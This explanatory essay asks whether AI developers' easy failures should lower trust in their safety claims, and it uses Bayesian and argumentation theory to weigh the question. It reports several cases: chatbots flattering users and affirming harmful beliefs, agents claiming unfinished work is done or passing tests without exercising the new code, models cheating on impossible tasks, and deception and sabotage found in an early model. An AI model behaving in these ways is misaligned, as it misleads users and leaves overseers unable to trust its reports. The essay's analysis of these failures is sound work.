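# Should a poor record on easy AI failures reduce trust in safety claims?

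## What are the easy failures, and whose safety claims do they put in doubt?

Developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, regularly make safety claims, which are statements about how dangerous a model is or what they will do to keep it safe. Their models also have easy failures, which are faults that a layperson can recognise and that the developer says it does not want. For example, a chatbot praises a bad idea, or reports that it has finished a job when it hasn't. People disagree about whether easy failures should make the public believe developers less on harder matters, such as how to control systems more capable than any person. The disagreement also extends to the credibility of people who warn about AI and of people who think those warnings are foolish.

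### ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained that it now praised almost any idea they put to it, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it supported outright delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an exchange in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning that a model fits its answers to what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of the truth.

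OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the system prompt (the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's words) that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It gave a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the last stage of training, a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

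The account of the review before launch is more awkward for OpenAI. Automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. It launched the update because it gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. It then said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, treat faults such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch even when metrics looked good, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

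OpenAI had already written that it did not want this behaviour. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy.

### Grok's "MechaHitler" posts, July 2025

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, four days after Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly, the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler", spread stereotypes about Jewish surnames, and recommended Hitler when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the supposed problem, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI stopped Grok's replies that evening.

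Accounts of the cause differ. NPR traced the posts to a line that xAI had added to the system prompt over the weekend, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. In a statement quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that a software update late on 7 July had unexpectedly pulled in old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. After experimenting with those instructions, xAI blamed three lines that told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a post of 12 July, reproduced by Maginative (2025), Musk wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt and that too much "garbage" was coming in from the foundation model, the trained network underneath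 the instructions.

All three could be partly right, since an instruction can bring out behaviour a model learned from its training data. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, gave NPR roughly that explanation. This was Grok's third round of trouble that year. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists the earlier ones. In February users found that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and an xAI engineer blamed an employee. In May Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change, and promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from altering them without review.

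### Models that oversell their work

The most common easy failure in professional use may be a less obvious one, in which a model misreports its own work. Ryan Greenblatt described it in April 2026 in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. He had been working mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and found that they exaggerated what they had done, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished.

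His examples are mundane. He asked a model to set up some computers with an existing script, and the model told him the job was done even though the script had printed errors. He asked it to convert a program to a different way of running its tasks. The model wrote new versions of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new code. It called the result an "additive approach". He also built a checkpoint that let the model stop only after stating that it had completed the task thoroughly, and the model sometimes said so when it was false.

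Greenblatt qualifies his account. He uses models on very hard tasks, often unsupervised for long stretches and on work that is difficult to check, and he expects ordinary programming to go better. He had not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie, and when asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted that they had not. He had seen only a little of the more drastic misconduct in which a model crosses security boundaries to complete a task, though agents being tested did reach the systems of outside organisations later in 2026.

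The post bears on trust because Greenblatt found Anthropic's models behaved much worse than its system cards had led him to expect. System cards are the reports in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. He attributes part of the gap to his unusual usage and part to Anthropic fitting its models too closely to its own measurements and in-house experience. He can't explain the rest, but suggests that commercial incentives or other biases may account for it. His account draws on his own heavy use and what acquaintances told him, so it can't replace a measured rate. But it is detailed, and it comes from someone who thought these particular problems had about a 70% chance of being greatly reduced within a year and about a 45% chance of being virtually gone.

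### Whether newer models still do it

Sycophancy persists in AI models. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one AI model play a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with the model under test for up to 25 turns, with a new argument each turn. Half of the conversations began with a question that had a false factual premise, and half with one that assumed a stereotype. They counted a collapse only when the tested model asserted the false premise or the stereotype in its own voice, without qualification.

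| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

Few real users argue for 25 turns, so the right-hand figures are stress-test results. The factual columns also include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model lacked the right answer from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, although a human checker agreed with 88% of its verdicts. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's working notes, the correct answer was still there in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed, so ignorance cannot explain those cases. When pressed to agree that traffic lights detect cars by weight, DeepSeek's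 model wrote in its notes that agreeing would be a lie and planned to add a correction, but then agreed without one.

There has been progress too. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots as ordinary users encounter them, found ChatGPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o and less inclined to reinforce delusions, though substantial levels of both remained. Its authors take the improvement as a sign that company policy makes a difference. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that two researchers, one of them Owen Queen of Stanford, tested twenty newer models for 50 published oddities of language models. Nearly half had practically disappeared, after 16 months on average, and the newest models hardly ever invented references, but three faults had grown stronger, including sycophancy.

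There is less evidence on overselling. Greenblatt guessed from Anthropic's published documents that its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, was somewhat but not hugely better. He noted that it still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks after clear instructions not to. Grok's outburst was one episode, which ended when xAI took the bot offline, but xAI described a chatbot taking on the leanings of whoever is talking to it, and that looks closely related to sycophancy.

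### What "easy" means

When people complain that a company can't get even the easy things right, they may mean that the fault is easy to notice, that it is easy to prevent, or that a person would find the task easy. A failure can be easy in one of these senses but not in the others.

Anyone could notice Grok's posts, and ChatGPT's users noticed the flattery within days. Milder flattery is harder to notice. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* summarises a *Science* study in which Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and their co-workers found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They consider this kind of sycophancy much harder to detect than agreement with a false fact, because there is no objective truth to check it against. Overselling is even harder to notice. Greenblatt assigned one model to review another's write-ups, and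 the write-ups often fooled it. But overselling is still an easy failure in the sense that anyone can see "done" was untrue once somebody points at the error message.

Preventing the April episode would have taken little extra work, because OpenAI already had people researching neighbouring problems but had not made their work part of the release process. Removing the underlying tendency to agree with users has proved difficult for every developer. Users like agreement, and the *Science* study, as quoted in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, describes "perverse incentives" because the feature that does the harm also keeps people engaged. Memory makes the problem worse. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that a stored profile of the user increased agreeableness more than anything else the researchers examined. Musk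 complained that it was "surprisingly hard" to keep Grok off both political extremes. He had a strong motive to say so that week, but the record of the other companies makes the complaint plausible.

Counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" is the standard example of a task that is easy for a person. Strong models used to get it wrong and now almost always get it right. Nearly everyone finds it easier still not to praise Hitler, which is why Grok's posts seemed so damning. But comparing models with people can mislead. Greenblatt writes that he would consider a colleague who behaved like his models pathologically dishonest, but adds that traits which go together in people need not go together in an AI. Some easy failures are also common among people, many of whom flatter their friends. The *Science* study compared the models with strangers on a Reddit forum, who had no friendship to protect.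 Where the forum had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models still took that person's side 51% of the time.

An easy failure is easy to recognise once someone has noticed it, but it may be very hard to fix. If a developer could easily have prevented a fault and didn't, that counts as evidence of carelessness. A fault that nobody knows how to prevent reflects more on the whole industry's methods, and it mainly damages the credibility of those who claimed to have the problem under control.

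### Speakers and what they ask people to believe

A car repair can illustrate most of the terms used to judge a speaker. Testimony is a statement offered for belief on the speaker's word, such as a mechanic telling a customer that the brake pads are worn. An argument gives reasons that the listener can assess without relying on anyone's word, as when the mechanic takes off the wheel and holds the pad against a gauge. Competence is knowing, which here means being able to tell a worn pad from a sound one. Honesty is saying what one knows, including that the pads are fine when selling new ones would have made money. Reliability is how closely a speaker's statements follow the truth. It requires both competence and honesty, since a truthful mechanic who misreads the gauge is as unreliable as a skilled one who lies. The mechanic's track record is every past diagnosis whose outcome is known, including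 the correct ones that no customer reviewed.

A model's false report is a product fault and does not make its developer dishonest. The April update is evidence against OpenAI's competence at testing. The evidence about its honesty is mixed at worst, since the public knows about the uneasy testers and the missing test only because OpenAI disclosed them. Greenblatt's complaint about the system cards bears more directly on honesty, but he leaves open how much of the gap is due to bias.

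Three groups' credibility is at stake, including developers and the people who warn of danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long argued that superintelligent AI would be catastrophic, uses both the Grok posts and Greenblatt's account as evidence in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a similar list in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the cases are consistent with AI systems having strange drives that overlap with helpfulness only under ordinary conditions. They also grant that lessons from today's models may not carry over to much smarter ones.

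The third group denies the danger, but for different reasons. Some of its members think the systems are too limited to threaten anyone, and chatbots' failure to count letters supported that view until models learned to do it. Others expect developers to fix serious faults in the ordinary course of business, and persistent sycophancy counts against that view.

One person can belong to more than one group. MIRI points out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all acknowledged a risk of human extinction from AI, so developers are also among those warning about AI.

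Whether an easy failure puts a safety claim in doubt depends on the kind of claim as well as on who makes it. Some claims report facts that only the speaker knows. After the outside testers Apollo Research found sabotage and deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic stated that the released version behaved roughly like other models on the market. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Anthropic added that it had not run the same evaluations on the released version and was relying on similar tests of its own. Readers of the model's system card therefore have to rely almost entirely on Anthropic's competence and honesty.

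A promise about conduct is different because, when it is made, there is no fact yet for anyone to know. OpenAI committed in May 2025 to blocking launches over behavioural faults, and only its later launches could show whether it meant it.

Other claims are arguments or forecasts about future systems. Outsiders can examine the arguments for themselves. In a 2023 passage quoted by MIRI, OpenAI's Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever argued that current methods of controlling AI will not be enough, because they depend on human supervision and people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. A reader can challenge either premise without knowing who wrote it. Forecasts are only partly open to this kind of checking. Greenblatt gives reasons for expecting improvement, but his 70% figure rests on his judgement, so anyone who adopts it is partly taking his word until the year is up.

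The flattery update does not affect the premises of Leike and Sutskever's argument. It casts more doubt on factual reports, even if nobody lied. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI could truthfully have published the sentence "our tests looked good".

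## When does it matter who is making the claim?

The speaker's identity matters when listeners have to take the speaker's word for a claim, and much less when they can check the reasons given. Most safety claims rest partly on the speaker's word and partly on checkable reasons, and few listeners can check everything.

### Attacking the speaker

An ad hominem is an objection to the speaker instead of to what the speaker says. In an example from Lander University's open textbook *Introduction to Logic*, the Democrats claim that a protective tariff would raise the cost of living, and an opponent replies by bringing up something the party got wrong in the past. The reply is irrelevant because the party's past mistake doesn't change how the tariff would affect prices. Textbooks call this a fallacy because you can't show that an argument is bad without saying what is wrong with it.

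David Hitchcock, a philosopher at McMaster University, thinks textbooks are wrong to class attacking the speaker as a fallacy. In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* he uses a standard definition of a fallacy as a mistake in reasoning that people make fairly often and that tends to deceive them. Attacks on a speaker don't fit this definition because they are sometimes legitimate, and a fallacy must always be a mistake. He adds in *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* that someone who doubts a statement made on a person's say-so isn't evading an argument, because none was given. Ralph Johnson and Tony Blair keep the fallacy in their textbook, but they also allow attacks on people cited as authorities and on candidates for office. The disagreement is largely about the label, since neither side would defend the reply about the tariff.

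Douglas Walton, who studied everyday argument at the University of Windsor, treated the ad hominem as a pattern of reasoning that can succeed or fail. His *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010) describes the simplest form, which starts from the premise that a person has a bad character and concludes that nobody should accept the person's argument. In another form, the tu quoque, the critic points to conduct that contradicts the speaker's words. Walton suggests that critics ask how good the evidence for the accusation is, whether character is relevant in this kind of discussion, and whether they want to reject the claim outright or only give less weight to this person's support for it.

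A lawyer is justified in showing that a witness has often lied, because the jury has only the witness's word. But a history of lying does not prove that the events never happened. *Case Study of the Use of a Circumstantial Ad Hominem* describes many personal attacks in politics as quite reasonable, some as fallacious, and others as merely weak because the attacker offers too little support. Walton still called personal attack "inherently dangerous and emotional" in *Personal attack in argumentation* (2012).

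Walton's last question separates two uses of an easy failure. ChatGPT's flattery is a fair reason to give less weight to OpenAI's assurance that its next model is well tested. Citing it to reject Leike and Sutskever's argument about supervision, however, would repeat the mistake about the tariff.

### Argument screens off authority

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky used probability theory to explain why good reasons can make a speaker's identity nearly irrelevant. He imagines a listener, Arthur, who hears two surprising statements about rocks, both given without reasons. Arthur gives the statement from Barry, a famous geologist, a 90% chance of being true. He gives the one from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record, a 10% chance.

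Arthur then hears two surprising statements about physics, one from David and one from Ernie. David supports his with a detailed explanation and references, while Ernie's explanation contains several leaps of faith. Both say they have given the best explanation they can. Arthur gives David's statement a 90% chance of being true and Ernie's a 10% chance.

Authority and argument look equally powerful until Yudkowsky supplies the missing information in each case. Barry and Charles both give full technical arguments, which are equally good, and David and Ernie turn out to have about the same credentials. Barry's fame should now give him at most a small advantage over Charles, while David should keep his large lead over Ernie. Knowing how eminent a speaker is doesn't remove the need to hear the arguments, but a listener who fully knows the arguments learns little more from the speaker's eminence.

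Yudkowsky explains the difference with a garden sprinkler. At night the sprinkler runs 10% of the time, and while it runs there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9% (10% of 90%), but should raise it to 90% on learning that the sprinkler is running. Once they know the sprinkler is running, knowing that it is night should not change the figure, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Statisticians say that the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

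He then arranges truth, arguments and experts in a similar chain:

truth → good arguments → expert belief

True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts come to believe them because they meet those arguments. A listener who knows only that an expert believes something can work backwards, first to the likely existence of good arguments and then to the likely truth of the claim. But if the listener already knows how good the arguments are, the expert's belief adds nothing:

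P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The left side is the probability that the claim is true, given the quality of the argument and the expert's belief. The right side leaves out the expert's belief but has the same value.

Some readers of the essay objected that Yudkowsky had asserted this asymmetry without showing it. One said that the essay, slightly reworded, could argue just as plausibly that authority screens off argument. The complaint is partly fair, because the scenarios only describe how a sensible listener would react, and the equation holds only if the chain is right. Still, there is a good reason to draw the chain in that direction. Experts usually form beliefs in response to evidence, and their beliefs don't create that evidence. The reverse chain would fit a sect whose members invent arguments for whatever their leader already thinks, in which case the leader's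 belief would be poor evidence of anything.

The objection has more force when the listener is not an expert, because a non-expert can observe only how good an argument seems. Suppose a patient reads an article against a treatment, and an oncologist who has read the same article still recommends the treatment. The oncologist's opinion is probably a better measure of the article's quality than the patient's own impression, so the patient should give it more weight. Yudkowsky's equation doesn't cover this case, because he assumes that Arthur can understand all the technical arguments, which he says would otherwise be "just impressive noises".

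### What the listener still takes on trust

A developer might defend a release by saying that it tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, that the model failed the tests, and that a model that fails them cannot give serious help, so the release is safe. An outsider can examine the third claim, and may suspect that the tests were too narrow or that the model performed below its ability. But the first two claims are reports of what happened inside the company. If the developer is dishonest or careless, those reports may be false, and then the argument fails. So a listener may be able to check an argument's logic and still have to rely on the speaker for its premises.

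The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls statements of this kind "esoteric", meaning that a layperson cannot establish whether they are true. In *Experts* (2001), he observes that laypeople also struggle to judge how strongly an expert's evidence supports the conclusion. He thinks they can still sometimes learn from a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more, even if the audience can't assess any single answer. Goldman gives less weight to quick, smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can produce those without knowing much.

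Who is speaking also matters when the speaker leaves out some of their reasons. Arthur could ignore Ernie's credentials because he believed Ernie had presented everything he took into account, but real speakers seldom do. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay remarked that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Another pointed out that the "good arguments" in the chain are the ones the expert heard, which will always differ somewhat from the ones the expert passes on. The expert's belief is therefore still evidence about what the listener didn't hear.

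The information an expert leaves out can support their claim, as when a geologist has seen many supporting cases and mentions only two. Omission can also mislead, as when a developer runs ten tests and describes only the seven that went well. The developer's premises would be true, but the listener would have only its honesty to rely on. Someone who judged the April 2025 ChatGPT update by its automated test results alone would not have known that some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

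Yudkowsky accepts a version of this point. He writes that good authorities are more likely to know about any counterevidence, and that judging a step in an argument may take intuitions built over thirty years. He thinks people should give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from him. A good argument can overcome this small advantage, and Yudkowsky notes that he has found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

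### Choosing between experts

People who can't assess the arguments may still be able to assess the experts. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence they can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. The 2026 dispute about AI and jobs includes some evidence of each kind.

Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says AI will wipe out half of entry-level white-collar work, and that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, has said this will happen within 18 months. Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, disagrees. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls the idea that AI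 will erase 20% of jobs "ridiculously stupid". The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Amodei's covers only entry-level white-collar work.

A layperson can follow some of the arguments. LeCun says that new technologies have taken about 15 years to deliver the productivity gains they promised, and that new jobs appear as old ones go. On the other side, Angelo cites Anthropic research that found AI theoretically capable of the tasks in many law, business and finance roles. These arguments barely address each other, and neither is clearly stronger. Employers may not dismiss people just because AI can do their tasks, and AI may not follow the same course as earlier technologies.

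LeCun tells people to listen to economists, many of whom doubt that AI will eliminate large parts of the entry-level workforce. How much their agreement adds depends on how they reached it. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Counting the followers adds nothing to the guru's own opinion, even if he is usually right. For a second expert's agreement to add weight, this condition has to hold:

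P(second agrees | first believes, claim true) > P(second agrees | first believes, claim false)

Once one expert believes a claim, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. One endorsement then doubles the odds that a claim is true, and endorsements from two such experts who worked independently quadruple them. But if the second expert agrees with the first nine times out of ten whether or not the claim is true, the two endorsements together only double the odds, and more followers of the same kind would not raise them further. Economists who have each studied different employment data should therefore count for more than economists who repeat the same historical comparison.

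The economists also have more relevant credentials. LeCun won his Turing Award for work on AI, not labour markets. Business Today (2026) quotes an April post in which he told people not to listen to Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, "or me on this topic". By that standard, his verdict on the 20% figure a few weeks later deserves little weight apart from the reasons he gave for it.

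To show how interests affect experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies paid for by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. Bias need not explain the whole gap, since companies may have chosen to study their more promising drugs, but a reader would still want to know who paid. In the jobs dispute, Amodei and LeCun both have commercial interests, so comparing their interests is less decisive than it would be if only one of them did.

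Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. A layperson in 2001 could not work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. An expert who repeatedly gets such questions right must know something that others don't, particularly when a question has too many possible answers for luck to be plausible. Suleyman's forecast can also be checked, because it has a deadline. Angelo reports that unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 fell from 9.2% in September 2025 to 6.4% in March 2026. This is evidence against a general collapse in hiring having already begun, but it doesn't test Suleyman's forecast, because the figure covers every occupation and the deadline had not arrived.

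Goldman's tests therefore give a layperson a reason to prefer economists to AI executives on this subject, but little help in choosing between Amodei and LeCun. Some philosophers doubt that the method can do much better. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that a novice is extremely unlikely to succeed in settling the issue alone, but calls for abandoning the search for a general solution. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices, so a credential does not guarantee impartial judgement.

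### "Fibbers' forecasts are worthless"

The British writer Dan Davies proposed a much harsher rule for judging speakers in a 2004 blog post about the Iraq War. He had correctly predicted that the war would go badly, and *Dan Davies's one-minute MBA* (2023) recounts that he credited lessons from business school. One lesson was that good ideas don't need lots of lies told about them to win public acceptance. Another was that "fibbers' forecasts are worthless". If you doubt a forecaster's integrity, he wrote, you can't use the forecast even as a starting point, because trying to adjust a dishonest figure towards the truth is futile. He also stressed auditing, and said that companies which never compare finished projects with the original projections deserve the bad forecasts they get.

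In 2026 a writer on AI safety revived the maxim and applied it to AI laboratories. The writer accepted that people should judge an abstract argument without regard to its source. But managers and voters often have to decide whether to let a particular company pursue a project, or whether to act on a claim they can't verify. Then it matters whether the company has made misleading statements, or broken supposedly binding commitments once they became slightly inconvenient. The writer also applied the maxim to AI models, arguing that nobody should assume a model with a record of deception has the goals its developer intended. A truthful record is weaker evidence of good goals, since a model might behave well only until it had an opportunity to do otherwise.

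Whether such a forecast is worthless depends on how the forecaster misleads. If a builder always finishes two months after the promised date, a client who knows this can add two months. But a date chosen only to win the contract carries no information about the actual finish date, even if it happens to be right. Davies's maxim fits the second case but is too strong for the first, where the promised date still depends on when the work will be finished.

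The same reasoning applies to safety claims. If a developer would call its model safe whether or not it was, the claim should not change a listener's opinion of the model's safety. It would be evidence of danger only if the developer were more likely to make it about dangerous models than about safe ones.

One speaker can also make both worthless and valuable statements. Among the cancer studies, those from companies so rarely reached unfavourable conclusions that a reader learns little when one does not. An unfavourable conclusion from a company's study is much more telling, because the company had a reason to prefer a different result. For the same reason, OpenAI's admission that it had no release test for sycophancy deserves more credence than a general assurance about its testing would. A listener who applied Davies's maxim to everything a suspect company said would dismiss its most credible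 statements.

Davies's maxim also applies only to fibs, so an easy failure in a model would count under it only if the developer knew about the failure and told the public otherwise.

### "Don't listen to CEOs"

Financial interest is the most common reason to suspect that a speaker would make the same claim whether or not it were true. In the interview Axios published in May 2026, LeCun's first advice to people frightened by AI was "Don't listen to CEOs", because they have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. He meant executives who keep describing each new model as more powerful, and potentially more catastrophic, than the last.

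LeCun's objection has some force against testimony. An executive has a reason to say the company's product is powerful whether or not it is, so listeners should discount the statement. Warnings are harder to interpret, because an executive who says a product could destroy jobs or threaten humanity is advertising its power but may also be inviting regulation and frightening customers. LeCun assumes the advertising motive is stronger. He may be right, but he would need evidence about the particular executives to show it.

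The motive to sell AI doesn't seem to determine everything executives say about it. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for many of the same customers, yet Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) describes their leaders as splitting into opposed camps on whether AI will gut white-collar work or supercharge it. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, had just repeated his company's warnings at a Vatican conference on AI ethics. A shared interest in selling AI can't explain this disagreement, though it might explain why both companies say AI will be powerful enough to transform office work. The disagreement also doesn't show that either company is following the evidence, since each may have chosen the message that suits its brand.

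The objection about motives doesn't refute the executives' arguments. If Amodei reasons from published employment figures, his shares in Anthropic don't change the figures or what follows from them, though they do give a listener reason to check whether he left any out. Besides questioning motives, LeCun addresses the claim itself. He says that current models are still not very good at reasoning, and that AI researchers have a long history of expecting human-level machines too soon. He also says that talk of extinction is making some high-school students depressed, which is a reason to speak carefully about the risk but not evidence that the risk is small.

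LeCun also has a commercial interest. He is the executive chairman of AMI Labs, which Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) says he founded, and he is building AI systems there to overcome the reasoning limits he sees in today's models. NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) reports that he warned in January that the industry was misguided to rely so heavily on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. If investors believe him, his company becomes more attractive to them, so the reason he gave for ignoring CEOs also applies to him as an executive chairman.

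In his April post, LeCun told people to ignore him on jobs because he isn't an economist. But competence alone doesn't settle whether to trust him on the limits of language models, where he is highly competent and also has the most to gain. Expertise and self-interest often go together, because many of the people who know most about advanced AI own or work for companies that build it. Ignoring everyone with a stake would exclude much of the available knowledge and overlook the possibility that their beliefs came before their interests. LeCun may have founded his company because he already thought language models were limited, just as Amodei may warn about AI because he is worried about it.

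Listeners can discount what LeCun says about his competitors' models for the same reason he gives for discounting what his competitors say. But they can test his claims about reasoning without knowing his motives, because anyone with access to the models can give them problems and check the answers.

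## How much should an easy failure lower trust?

Someone who can't check a developer's safety claims must decide how much to trust them, and how much less to trust them after an easy failure. Probability theory offers a way to work this out. Nobody has measured how often trustworthy and untrustworthy developers produce easy failures, so a worked example needs invented figures, but it still shows what the answer depends on.

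### A source that is either reliable or random

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, asked how a measuring instrument that may be faulty can still support a scientific hypothesis. They assumed that an instrument is either reliable, and always reports the truth, or unreliable, and gives a positive report with a fixed probability, *a*, whatever the truth is. The user doesn't know which kind it is, but assigns a probability, *r*, to it being reliable.

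The same model can describe a developer that says "this model is safe". If the model really is safe, there are two ways for the listener to hear those words. The developer may be reliable, with probability r, and say "safe" because it is true. Or it may be unreliable, with probability 1 − r, and say "safe" anyway, with probability a. If the model is dangerous, only an unreliable developer will call it safe. So:

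P("safe" | model is safe) = r + (1 − r)a

P("safe" | model is dangerous) = (1 − r)a

Dividing the top line by the bottom one gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = 1 + r / ((1 − r)a)

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, the listener multiplies their prior odds on the claim by this ratio. If r is zero, the ratio is 1 and the developer's word changes nothing, which is the case Davies had in mind when he called fibbers' forecasts worthless. The ratio grows as r rises and never falls below 1, so in this model hearing "safe" from a distrusted developer never raises the listener's estimate of the danger.

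Bovens and Hartmann's own formula has an extra step because their instruments test a consequence of a hypothesis rather than the hypothesis itself. The version above treats the developer as reporting directly on whether the model is safe.

### An easy failure and a hard one

Suppose a listener thinks a new model is as likely to be safe as dangerous. They trust its developer fairly well (r = 0.8) and assume that an unreliable developer would call its model safe 90% of the time (a = 0.9). The likelihood ratio is then about 5.4, so the developer's safety claim raises the listener's belief that the model is safe from 50% to about 84%.

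Belief stops at 84% even though a reliable developer in this example is never wrong. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, point out that a partly reliable source can move belief only so far, however strong the evidence it reports. Even if a developer claimed to have run ten thousand tests instead of ten, the listener would still have to allow for the chance that the claim means nothing.

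Now suppose the developer has an easy failure before making the claim. The listener thinks a reliable developer would have had a 5% chance of letting it happen and an unreliable one a 40% chance, which makes the failure eight times as likely from an unreliable developer. Dividing the earlier 4-to-1 odds that this developer is reliable by eight gives 1 to 2, so r falls to 0.33. The same safety claim now raises belief to only 61%.

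A hard failure lowers trust much less. Suppose the developer fails at a task that 60% of reliable developers and 90% of unreliable ones would fail. The failure is only 1.5 times as likely from an unreliable developer, so r falls to 0.73 and the claim still raises belief to 80%.

| What the listener has learned | Chance that the developer is reliable | Likelihood ratio of "safe" | Belief in safety after hearing "safe" |
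|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 80% | 5.4 | 84% |
| An easy failure | 33% | 1.6 | 61% |
| A hard failure | 73% | 4.0 | 80% |

The easy failure reduces the effect of the developer's assurance by about two thirds. It counts for more because good developers usually avoid it, not because it does more harm. A failure is evidence against a developer only to the extent that a better developer would have been less likely to have it.

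So a failure should lower trust a lot only if it is easy to prevent, not just easy to notice. If reliable developers had a 30% chance of the failure instead of 5%, r would fall only to 0.75 and belief only to 81%. Chatbots' tendency to agree with their users may be easy to notice but hard to prevent, since every developer has struggled to remove it. OpenAI's launch of the April 2025 update without a test for flattery is closer to the easily prevented failure in the table.

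The same rule applies in reverse to successes. Avoiding the easy failure raises r only from 0.80 to 0.86, because most unreliable developers would have avoided it too. Succeeding at the hard task raises r from 0.80 to 0.94, because a reliable developer has a 40% chance of doing so and an unreliable one only 10%. A developer with one easy failure and one hard success ends up with r at 0.67, twice the figure a listener would get by counting only the failure.

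### Bad news counts for more than good news

In this example, hearing "safe" slightly lowers trust in the developer. A reliable developer would say it only half the time, because the listener thinks half of such models are safe, but an unreliable one would say it 90% of the time. The words are therefore what the listener would expect from an unreliable developer, and r drops from 0.80 to 0.69. (The 84% already allows for this.)

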